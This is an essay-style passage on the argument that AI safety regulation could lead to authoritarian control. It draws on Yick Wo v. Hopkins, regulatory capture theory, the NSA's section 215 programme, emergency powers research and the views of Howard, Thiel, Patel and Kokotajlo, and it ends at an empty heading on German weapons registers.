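# AI safety regulation and the fear of authoritarian control

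## The worry and the argument behind it

AI safety regulation is the laws and official procedures meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It ranges from requirements to test models or publish safety plans up to licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Many objections to it concern cost or lost innovation, but some critics object on political grounds. They argue that AI is not dangerous enough to justify new state powers, and that such powers would lead to authoritarian control, meaning rule in which those in power can punish or silence opponents without effective checks from courts, elections or a free press. They expect this outcome even if safety advocates and the people who draft the rules mean well.

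### A fire ordinance in San Francisco

The worry is much older than AI. One of its clearest American examples is a fire-safety ordinance that San Francisco passed in 1880, which required the consent of the city's board of supervisors to run a laundry in a wooden building. Laundries in brick or stone buildings needed no consent. The hazard was real, since fires plagued the city and wooden buildings were more vulnerable to them, according to Open Casebook's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*. By the same account, Chinese workers made up 89 percent of the area's laundry workers.

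The permit figures come from facts the city admitted, recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). Yick Wo, a laundry owner, and 200 other Chinese owners asked to stay in buildings they had used as laundries for more than twenty years. The board refused them all. It granted every application from owners who were not Chinese, except the one from Mrs. Mary Meagles. About 80 laundries with non-Chinese owners kept operating in wooden buildings, and the only difference the city noted was that these had no scaffolds on their roofs.

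Yick Wo kept his laundry open and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*. Justice Stanley Matthews, who wrote the opinion, found that the Chinese owners had met every requirement that the law or the responsible officials thought necessary against fire and disease, and that the city gave no reason for refusing them "except the will of the supervisors". California's highest court had called the board of supervisors' power a "not unusual discretion", but Matthews disagreed. Discretion, in the sense that also matters for AI policy, is an official's freedom to decide a case without fixed criteria. The Court held that a city may not give its officials arbitrary power to use at their own will. An older statute, which the Court quoted, already let the board forbid new wooden buildings within fixed limits, and a rule of that kind applies to every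 builder alike.

The Institute for Justice's *Yick Wo. v. Hopkins*, a summary by a libertarian law firm, says the ordinance's true purpose was to discriminate against the Chinese. If so, the fire risk was a pretext, a stated safety reason that hides a measure's real purpose from the start. Wikipedia's article *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* supports this reading by noting that the ordinance did not cover other wooden buildings where fires were common, including those with cooking stoves that posed the same risk. But some supervisors may have voted for the ordinance because they feared fire, and the board may only later have found it useful against the Chinese. That would be repurposing, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one, perhaps sincere, for which lawmakers created it.

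Pretext and repurposing have different remedies. Voters and legislators can sometimes catch a pretext early by asking whether the measure fits the danger. The honesty of the people who wrote a law offers no protection against repurposing, because someone else may misuse the power years later. Careful drafting can help by limiting what an official can do without giving a reason and by specifying who can overrule him. The Court's rule against arbitrary power works in both situations because it does not depend on what the supervisors intended in 1880.

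### The argument in five premises

The AI version of the worry is mostly about repurposing. Its proponents rarely lay it out in order, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. AI is not dangerous enough to justify the powers that safety advocates seek.
2. Those powers would rest on vague terms, such as "catastrophic risk", and would leave officials wide discretion.
3. Officeholders would have reasons to extend the powers or misuse them, for instance against critics, rivals or uncooperative firms.
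4. Courts and elections would not stop them, or not soon enough.
5. Control of AI would mean control of people's work, of the information that reaches them, and of policing.

The conclusion is that safety powers over AI would end in authoritarian control and that legislatures should not create them.

The laundry case fits part of this argument well, because the supervisors had wide discretion and a motive to abuse it. But San Francisco's fires were a serious danger, so the abuse did not depend on an exaggerated threat. A court did stop the board, but only six years after the ordinance, and by then the owners had described many of their businesses as "practically ruined". The case therefore supports the fear of discretion but only partly supports the idea that courts are useless.

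Some claims on the list are also in tension. People who say that AI poses little danger usually think of it as an ordinary technology, but anyone who says that controlling AI means controlling nearly everything must think it extraordinary. The two claims are compatible. The telephone network, for example, reached into every part of life without anyone fearing that it would wipe out humanity. But the more a critic stresses how much AI will run, the harder it is to be relaxed about what happens when it goes wrong. Most disagreements among the main proponents come from their different ways of dealing with this tension.

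### Howard and Mueller

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and suggested that the state might license the firms that build or release them. Howard considered two futures. If AI hits a limit, the rules would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates. He thought society could live with that. He was more concerned about the other future, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

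Howard argued that in that future the rules themselves would cause the disaster. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who wants a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. The people inside a few companies still have the whole model, which gives them a large advantage over everyone else. Rich outsiders will train their own, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million, and unscrupulous ones will steal a copy, which is easy to pass on because a model is just numbers. To prevent this, the state would have to monitor chips and eventually personal computers. A licensing board would have the final say over who may build models, which could make it "the most powerful group in the world". Howard feared something like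 a feudal order, with computing power in the hands of an elite, and he doubted that anyone could undo it.

So Howard feared the firms at least as much as the officials. He still wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in medicine, and a duty to disclose when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. But he opposed rules on building models, arguing that a model does no harm until someone uses it. The white paper had already argued that new abilities appear unpredictably and can take intensive testing to find, so a rule without tests before release may come too late. Howard dismissed the point as a non sequitur, but his own account gives it some force. If anyone can copy a model at no cost, the model may already be everywhere by the time a regulator sees a harmful use.

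Parts of Howard's 2023 essay are out of date. He wrote that "we have time", and relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX publicly agreed. This does not much affect Howard's core argument, because he built it for the case in which AI turns out to be very powerful.

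Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, starts from the opposite assumption. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a machine that can match people at nearly any mental task, an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If he is right, the powers a state builds up to contain AGI avert no danger from it, so there is no need to weigh that danger against the danger of state control. This is the simplest version of the argument, but also the one events could most easily undermine, because it loses most of its force if AGI arrives.

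### Thiel

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, makes the argument in religious language. In a series of private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. He said the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and then promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. In leaked recordings covered by the libertarian magazine Reason in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel describes the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He counts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of AI, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because, in his view, they argue for a world government.

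A reader can accept Thiel's political claim without the theology. In an interview that year with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, which d'Ancona quoted in the British weekly The New World, Thiel said that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance", and that a totalitarian world state is itself an existential risk. A world state is especially frightening because nobody can flee from it and no outside rival can defeat it. That makes it an extreme case of lock-in, a political order too entrenched to undo.

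Thiel has said that apocalyptic fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously, though he guesses that AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. He thinks a society without growth is even more dangerous than AI, and that AI is nearly the only source of growth left. His claim that AI does not justify new powers therefore depends on whether he is right about stagnation.

Thiel's argument has a gap between ordinary regulation and the world state, since a national law that requires safety tests is not a world government. To illustrate how such a system grows, he says that tax treaties, sanctions and the payment-messaging network SWIFT leave an American citizen no escape from taxation. Reason reports no comparable account for AI. He also described the United States as both "ground zero of the one-world state" and ground zero of the resistance to it, which suggests that a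 good deal depends on who is in office.

Thiel's later statements focus more sharply on people than on mechanisms. He and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things on July 15, 2026, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. The essay is a study of what Pope Benedict XVI believed about the end of the world. It mentions AI once, in a list of things young people fear, and does not discuss AI regulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presented it as a portrait of a technology regulator who builds harmonized rules in the name of safety, but that description fits the lectures better.

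At the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV had unintentionally become a "Chinese communist agent" by asking for rules on AI, as Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. Tuddenham reports that in closed lectures in Nashville in September and October, Thiel presented AI regulation as a path toward centralized control and said that the pope and former President Obama were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. This last claim, that the two men are using AI as a pretext, is not essential to the larger argument and is hard to reconcile with the picture of sincere activists who make a tyrant's rise easier without foreseeing it.

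### Patel, and the argument without its first premise

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, published his version of the argument, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, in March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. He calls the development of superintelligence terrifying and unprecedented. He also accepts the main case for regulation, which is that safety measures cost money and slow a company down, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind, and they achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them. But he still opposes the kind of regulator that Anthropic has in mind for the most advanced systems, with powers closer to those of nuclear or financial regulators.

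His first argument is that terms such as "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. If a model told its users that the administration's tariffs were a mistake, an official could call it manipulative and block its release. An official could also call a model a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk because its makers trained it to refuse unlawful orders. These cases are invented, but in each one the official could act by interpreting the rule as written, without breaking it.

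Patel supports the claim that officials would do such things by showing how they have used older laws. The supply-chain power that the Pentagon used against Anthropic dates from a 2018 defence bill and was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. After 2001, the National Security Agency interpreted a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as permission to collect the records of practically every phone call in America for years. Judges on a secret court reviewed and approved the programme, which is his best evidence that courts may fail as a check.

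Patel's account of what control of AI would mean goes further than anyone else's here. He expects AI to make up 99 percent of the workforce within 20 years, including in the army and the civil service. For policing, he estimates the cost of having AI monitor America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. The workforce forecast is a guess, but the camera arithmetic is sound if one accepts the inputs. Even a much slower fall in prices would only delay these lower costs by some years.

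Howard and Patel together show how the argument changes if AI is dangerous. The claims about vague terms, officeholders' motives and weak checks are unaffected, because they don't depend on how dangerous AI is. The claim about what control of AI would bring gets stronger, because an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is also worth seizing. But it no longer follows that a legislature should simply refuse the powers. It loses little by refusing them if the danger is small, but if the danger is large, refusing is also dangerous, and the legislature has to compare two bad outcomes and look for a rule that limits both.

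Patel more or less accepts this. He expects some AI regulation, and he admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to take control. He proposes narrower laws that would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and the government's own use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship. If only one entity could build the most powerful systems, he would not accept a private company in that position. But he expects many competitors, and says that this is his real disagreement with people who want the state to take charge.

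A supporter of regulation can use Patel's examples against his argument, because every power on his list came from a law that had nothing to do with AI. If the Pentagon can use a statute about Huawei or steel mills, declining to pass AI safety laws does not take that power away, and a careful new statute might even limit the government where the old ones do not. Patel replies that an apparatus built for AI would apply directly to what a government most wants to control. Both could be right about different laws, depending on how much each law adds to what officials can already do. A duty to publish a safety plan adds far less than a power to forbid a release.

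### Who gains from the argument

Several of the people in this debate have money at stake. Lichtenberg observes that Palantir's business depends on light oversight of surveillance technology, that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies, and that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Lichtenberg does not conclude that the theology is insincere. But Thiel also was an early funder of MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works on the dangers of AI, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a LessWrong forum post. Howard defends open-source AI, and his own group publishes open-source AI software. He pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, which a licensing system could shield from new competitors.

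None of this settles whether the argument is right. An interest in the outcome is a good reason to check someone's evidence twice, whether they are a company head who favours a slowdown or an investor who opposes one. But Yick Wo had a financial interest in his laundry, and he was still right about the permits. A person's reputation doesn't settle the question either. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's for almost 25 years, asks readers to "consider the source" and recalls Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump, but those bets aren't evidence about AI regulation either way.

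### Fascism, serfdom and domination

Popular versions of the argument often use the word "fascism". Historians use it for a particular kind of movement, with Mussolini's Italy and Hitler's Germany as the main examples. Robert Paxton and Roger Griffin, two leading scholars of fascism, differ on the details, but both describe a mass movement of extreme nationalists that promises the rebirth of a nation in decline. Paxton adds that it is ready to use violence and abandon legal restraint. An AI licensing board has none of these features. In looser use, "fascism" means that the state directs formally private firms and controls what people may say. That is closer to what the critics fear, but it has no necessary link to fascist movements. Patel, for example, is thinking of the Chinese Communist Party's system when he warns of a government for which no company is truly private. The term "authoritarian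 control" describes what these critics fear without specifying an ideology.

"Enslavement" has a more interesting history. One source is Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), in which the economist argued that central planning of an economy leads step by step, and against the wishes of the planners, to the loss of political freedom. Another is the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit revived in the late twentieth century and which has nothing to do with the American party. On a common view of liberty, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Republicans answer with the case of a slave whose master is kind. The master never beats him and lets him do as he likes, so he suffers no interference, and yet he is plainly not free, because all of it depends on the master's mood. What he suffers from is domination: he is subject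 to another's arbitrary power, whether or not that power is used. (A separate debate asks whether people who restrain AI systems would be enslaving them, if those systems have minds, and there the supposed slaves are the machines.)

Matthews reasoned this way in 1886, when he wrote that to hold one's means of living at the mere will of another person is "the essence of slavery itself". On that view, the supervisors also dominated the owners of the 80 laundries they left alone, because those owners kept their businesses only as long as the board allowed it.

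The idea distinguishes between AI rules that otherwise look alike. A board that approves every model but could refuse any of them without giving a reason dominates every developer, even though it interferes with none. A strict statute with published criteria and a right of appeal may block more models and still dominate developers less. The same test applies to companies. If someone's job and news both depend on one firm's AI, and the firm can cut them off or quietly steer them as it pleases, then the firm dominates them. Howard recognized this when he worried about the few who hold the full models. The same concern gives a critic who objects to domination by the state some reason to want laws that bind the firms.

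## How control could grow without anyone intending it

The third premise of the critics' argument is that officeholders would have reasons to extend safety powers or misuse them. Economists and lawyers worked on versions of this claim long before anyone applied it to AI, and most of their explanations don't depend on bad intentions. The state may end up with more control than anyone involved wanted because officials do what their jobs reward, firms lobby for profits and voters ignore small changes. But the explanations differ a lot in what they predict. Some predict only that officials would refuse too often, which is much less serious than punishing opponents.

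### The official who fears blame

An official who approves a harmful product will probably hear about it, but if he refuses a good one, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Milton and Rose Friedman made this argument about the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Free to Choose* (1980). Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, had told Congress that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too many to count. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulators also try to limit how much their mistakes can hurt them, so they like simple rules that apply to everyone and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

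Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an official gets 100 units of blame for approving an AI model that does harm, and 1 unit for refusing a harmless one. If the chance of harm is p, his expected blame is 100p if he approves and 1 − p if he refuses, so he refuses once p exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. Now suppose a harmful approval is only 10 times as bad for society as a wrongful refusal. By the same calculation, society's threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The official therefore blocks every model with a chance of harm between 1 and 9 percent, although society would be better off if he approved them.

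The calculation assumes that nobody speaks up for the people who lose from a refusal. Sometimes they speak up for themselves, as AIDS activists did in the late 1980s, when they pushed the FDA to give patients earlier access to experimental drugs. The result also depends heavily on the 10 to 1 ratio. If the harm in question is a catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, society's threshold for refusal falls to about 0.01 percent. The official with his 100 to 1 ratio is then much too lenient, because he can lose no more than his job, however large the harm. Unequal blame therefore supports the charge of overcaution for ordinary products, but whether it does so for the most dangerous AI systems depends on the first premise, about how dangerous they are.

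### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked why an industry would want regulation. He started from the state's power to coerce people, which no firm has. An industry could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, whereas a rule that keeps rivals out protects the firms already there. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

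Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to care. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and thought an informed public would have voted them down. But nobody holds a referendum on each quota, and a consumer gains almost nothing by studying the subject. Oil companies profit greatly from the quotas, so they pay for campaigns and remember which politicians voted against them.

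Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where roads were good. The limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states fit all three predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only about a quarter. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, produced weaker results, which Stigler himself called "not robust". A critique in ProMarket fairly says that he "overclaims" when he writes that industry, as a rule, acquires regulation for its own benefit.

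His fellow Chicago economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still hurt competition. Large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove that a drug works than small ones can, and the American banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Howard and others fear that AI licensing would hurt competition in the same way. Stigler's own data, however, include a case where regulation favoured small firms. For political reasons, oil quotas gave small refiners import rights worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

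Simeon Djankov and three colleagues ran a much broader test in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002). They counted the procedures, days and fees required to open a simple firm legally in each of 85 countries. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. Countries with more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but did no better on measures such as water pollution or deaths from accidental poisoning. More democratic governments had lighter entry rules. These findings count against the idea that entry rules generally protect the public.

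Still, the study compares countries at one point in time, so it cannot show that the permits caused the corruption. Corrupt officials may invent permits in order to sell them. Philippe Aghion and colleagues suggested another possibility in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010): people who distrust each other demand more regulation, even from a government they know to be corrupt, and the regulation then keeps trust low. Neither study provides much evidence on whether a well-run democracy would become corrupt or authoritarian if it added one licensing system.

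Regulatory capture can also weaken rules, a possibility often left out of the argument about authoritarian control. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how AI companies use safety work to steer governments toward voluntary standards. In 2024, for example, Anthropic responded to a proposed California law by citing the young science of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that the companies are insincere. But if companies can influence policy this way, capture may shift control over AI from the state to the companies.

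### Baptists and bootleggers

Yandle reviewed proposed regulations in Washington and expected industry to oppose them. Instead, company representatives sometimes worried that he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule. He explained this with the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their competitors for a day. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public purpose, and both groups got what they wanted without having to agree on anything else.

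In a "Baptists and bootleggers" account of AI policy, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and the bootleggers would be large companies that can afford a licence when their rivals can't. The advocates can be entirely sincere, and their sincerity makes them useful to the companies. The theory applies equally well to opponents of regulation, because people who sincerely fear state control make good allies for investors who would profit from having no rules.

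A later paper in the same tradition, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), adds that the moral arguments that win can vary greatly from one administration to the next. A company that wants protection from rivals might therefore talk about safety under one president and national security under another. Yandle did not think such alliances last forever, because new technology, population shifts and price changes can turn a protective rule into a burden even for the firms that wanted it. He used this to explain the deregulation of American airlines, trucking and telephones.

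### Small steps that change the next vote

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh tries to replace the metaphor of a slippery slope with an explanation of how one decision makes another more likely. People often reply to slippery-slope arguments that society can draw a line between an acceptable first step and a feared later one. Volokh answers that the people who would draw that line tomorrow may not be the people who accept the first step today.

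His best example concerns street cameras. In his invented electorate, 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60 percent want cameras with both. But 30 percent of each pro-camera group would reject any system as too expensive. A proposal for the full system therefore gets only 42 percent and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 percent vote to add face recognition and the archive. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

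An AI register could work in the same way. If a law requires companies to report their large computing clusters, the state learns where the clusters are, which makes a later law that licenses or closes them cheaper to enforce. The register does not make the later law popular, however, and in Volokh's example a majority supported the full system in principle from the start.

Volokh describes several other routes:

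- Voters who know little about a subject may take the existence of a law as evidence that the law is sensible, and so accept a broader one.
- People who dislike a ban may dislike seeing it flouted even more, and then support harsh enforcement.
- A new agency or industry may acquire employees and clients who lobby for its growth.
- Each change may seem too small to be worth a fight.
- A victory may make a movement look powerful, so that legislators hesitate to oppose its next proposal.

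Volokh does not conclude that people should reject every first step. Blocking a modest measure can backfire if the public then demands something harsher, which seems a real possibility for AI after a serious accident. He also points out that a firm constitutional barrier to the feared later step makes it safer to support the first one. American gun owners have had such a barrier since 2008, when the Supreme Court's *Heller* decision protected them against confiscation, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* warns that a later court might overrule a 5–4 decision. By this reasoning, a legislature that wanted AI reporting without political control could require reports while barring officials from acting on a model's political opinions.

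### How "relevant" came to mean everything

A government can also extend a power without a new law, by reinterpreting a word. Patel's warning about vague terms relies partly on section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the appeals court ruling in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015) shows how the reinterpretation worked. The section let the government demand "any tangible things" if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized investigation. It excluded threat assessments, in which agents look for possible dangers without facts pointing to a particular case.

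Courts had long allowed grand juries to demand large sets of documents to find the few that mattered. Citing this practice, the government's lawyers argued that all telephone records were relevant, because the National Security Agency (NSA) might one day search the whole collection and find something useful. The records showed who had called whom, but not what was said. In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organizations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them. The secret court that Patel mentions, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, first approved such an application in 2006.

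The appeals judges found the interpretation "unprecedented and unwarranted". Earlier demands for documents had concerned particular people or events, or at least a limited period. These orders had no such limits and covered future calls. The judges said the same reasoning would let the government collect everyone's medical and financial records. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011, because many members had not known about it. Members who could read the briefing papers had to do so in secure rooms, without their staff.

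Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, made the programme public in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, recommended ending it, with two members dissenting. The board found no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover a previously unknown plot, according to Free Government Information. The appeals court ruled in May 2015. ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* explains that the court did not order an immediate stop because section 215 was due to expire on June 1. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act to end bulk collection, but the surveillance court let it continue for a 180-day transition period. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that had brought the case, challenged that decision. Collection stopped in November 2015, more than nine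 years after the first order.

This is strong evidence for the premise about vague terms, especially since the oversight board believed that officials had run the programme "in good faith" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). It is weaker evidence about courts than Patel suggests, because the secret court heard mainly from the government, and judges who heard both sides in public rejected the programme. The expiry date also mattered, because Congress had to pass a new law to keep any of the power. An authoritarian government would want mass collection, but having it did not make the American government authoritarian.

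### Crises and the ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs would have predicted that some powers in the Patriot Act, passed in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, would outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he described the ratchet effect, the tendency of state powers gained in a crisis to shrink only partly when it ends. When a war or depression makes people demand action, the government often uses commands, such as conscription or price controls, whose costs are harder to see than those of a tax. It gives up many of these powers after the crisis. But some agencies and court precedents remain, as do people who profit from them, and the public has become used to a larger role for the state. The state therefore enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. American employers, for instance, still withhold income tax from wages under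 a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for World War II.

However, wartime rationing ended, as did most price controls. To demonstrate a ratchet, a historian has to show that the state stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis, which is hard because governments in rich countries were also growing for other reasons. The theory also concerns the size and scope of government, both of which can grow without the government silencing anyone.

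*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tests the effect of emergencies on democracy more directly. The study, published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021, covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the chance of erosion in a given year were 4 percent in normal times, it would be 7 percent in an emergency. The paper's first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but found a 59 percent increase, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

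The title of that first edition compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. Leaders who already plan to weaken the courts may be the ones who declare emergencies, and the war or unrest behind an emergency could damage democracy on its own. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might harm democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers.

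Later work leaves the question open. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic backsliding and 34 at medium risk. It judged that the emergency measures of 47 other governments were unlikely to harm democracy in the long run. Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, compared five countries and linked emergencies to faster democratic erosion. According to a summary by the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, and increasingly used counterterrorism laws that restrict civil liberties. Emergency powers probably do help leaders who want to escape checks on their power, but the studies do not show how often they corrupt leaders who had no such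 plan. A standing duty to test AI models is also not a state of emergency, though it might make one less likely by preventing a disaster.

### Who gets the power, and how many get a turn

In "Why the worst get on top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek worried about who would want to run a government that plans a whole economy. People do not agree on whose needs should come first, so the planner needs a large group that will support him in everything. Hayek thought that such a group forms most easily among people with simple views and few firm convictions, and that hatred of an enemy unites them faster than any positive aim. Once the group has power, its leaders need subordinates who will break ordinary moral rules for the sake of the plan. He expected decent people to refuse or leave, so that ruthless people would be promoted.

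The argument is fairly convincing for a state that directs everything, but much less so for an office that checks safety reports, where a scrupulous person can do the job well and may even enjoy it. Someone who shares Patel's expectations about AI labour could reply that an office that controls AI would control nearly everything. In that case the problem is how much the office is allowed to decide, and a narrow mandate would attract fewer people who want power for its own sake.

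Many readers took Hayek to predict that the welfare state would end in tyranny, and it did not. Britain's Labour government nationalized coal, the railways and steel after 1945, then lost the 1951 election and left office. Sweden built one of the largest welfare states in the world and remained a democracy. Hayek later denied saying that every step toward socialism must lead to totalitarianism, and *The Road to Serfdom* accepts a guaranteed minimum income and some social insurance. His denial is fair, but it also limits what we can conclude from his argument about a single regulator.

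In 2010, Robert Lawson and J. R. Clark tested a related claim by Hayek and Milton Friedman that a society cannot have much political freedom without much economic freedom. They compared ratings of both for up to 123 countries, going back as far as 1970. Few countries combined high political freedom with low economic freedom, and fewer did over time. This pattern fits the claim, but it could also arise because democracies tend to choose open markets or because wealth encourages both kinds of freedom. A safety rule for a few AI companies would also hardly change a country's rating for economic freedom.

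A power can be misused even if ruthless people are no more likely than others to reach office, because many governments will hold it. If each of ten successive governments has an independent 10 percent chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This risk should concern even a legislator who trusts the present government.

But the calculation leaves out repeal and court review. If courts stop half of the abuses before they do serious damage, the figure falls to about 40 percent. If the power also expires after three governments, it falls to about 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that the risk of abuse under one government is independent of the risk under the others. If one country in ten abuses such powers under every government and the other nine never do, the chance for a randomly chosen country stays at 10 percent. But an abuse that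 weakens courts or elections makes the next one more likely. Because the calculation counts a single wrongful refusal the same as the end of free elections, 65 percent is not the chance of authoritarian control.

### Tabarrok and Kokotajlo

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok applied several of these ideas to AI. He argued that governments have strong incentives to care about the next election, military competition and well-organized groups. He expected them to neglect the worst risks from AI, which fall mostly outside a country's borders or after its leaders have left office, and to restrict civilian uses while building AI for weapons, propaganda and predictive policing. At a Senate hearing in 2023, one senator quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman about threats to human existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators wanted royalties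 for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

Tabarrok's main historical example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which he counts among the American environmental movement's greatest successes. He says the law now holds back clean energy because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. He concludes that even very successful safety advocacy can end up serving the opposite purpose. The act is a good example of a law that went wrong, but it led to delay and favouritism rather than political repression.

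One commenter asked why anyone should then trust firms, which care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied that owners do look ahead, since a retiring farmer who ruins his soil gets less for the farm. That incentive protects the farm but not the neighbours, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Tabarrok was telling safety advocates something they already knew. He wrote that they argue regulation often misfires but that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He agreed that capture was a serious danger and said he had called it the most likely outcome. But he compared regulation to surgery on a patient who would probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who put the risk of doom at 10 percent need not accept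 the measures favoured by those who put it above 80 percent. He thought the strongest proposals had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, by leading to totalitarianism or to governments handling the technical problem worse than companies would.

Tabarrok's argument about incentives does not show which of these risks is larger, and Kokotajlo's analogy works only for readers who already believe the patient is very ill. The two writers are closer on what to avoid, since Kokotajlo also opposes regulation in general and wants specific rules. His minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for thinking the systems will behave as intended. Officials would have little to refuse, and companies and governments would find it harder to run a secret project. His maximal proposal is a single United Nations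 project in which member countries vote on each major training run, which comes close to the world authority Thiel fears. Kokotajlo also saw some appeal in a simple pause, because he thought companies would find it harder to bend than a complicated set of rules.

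## Weapons registers in Germany, 1928 to 1938

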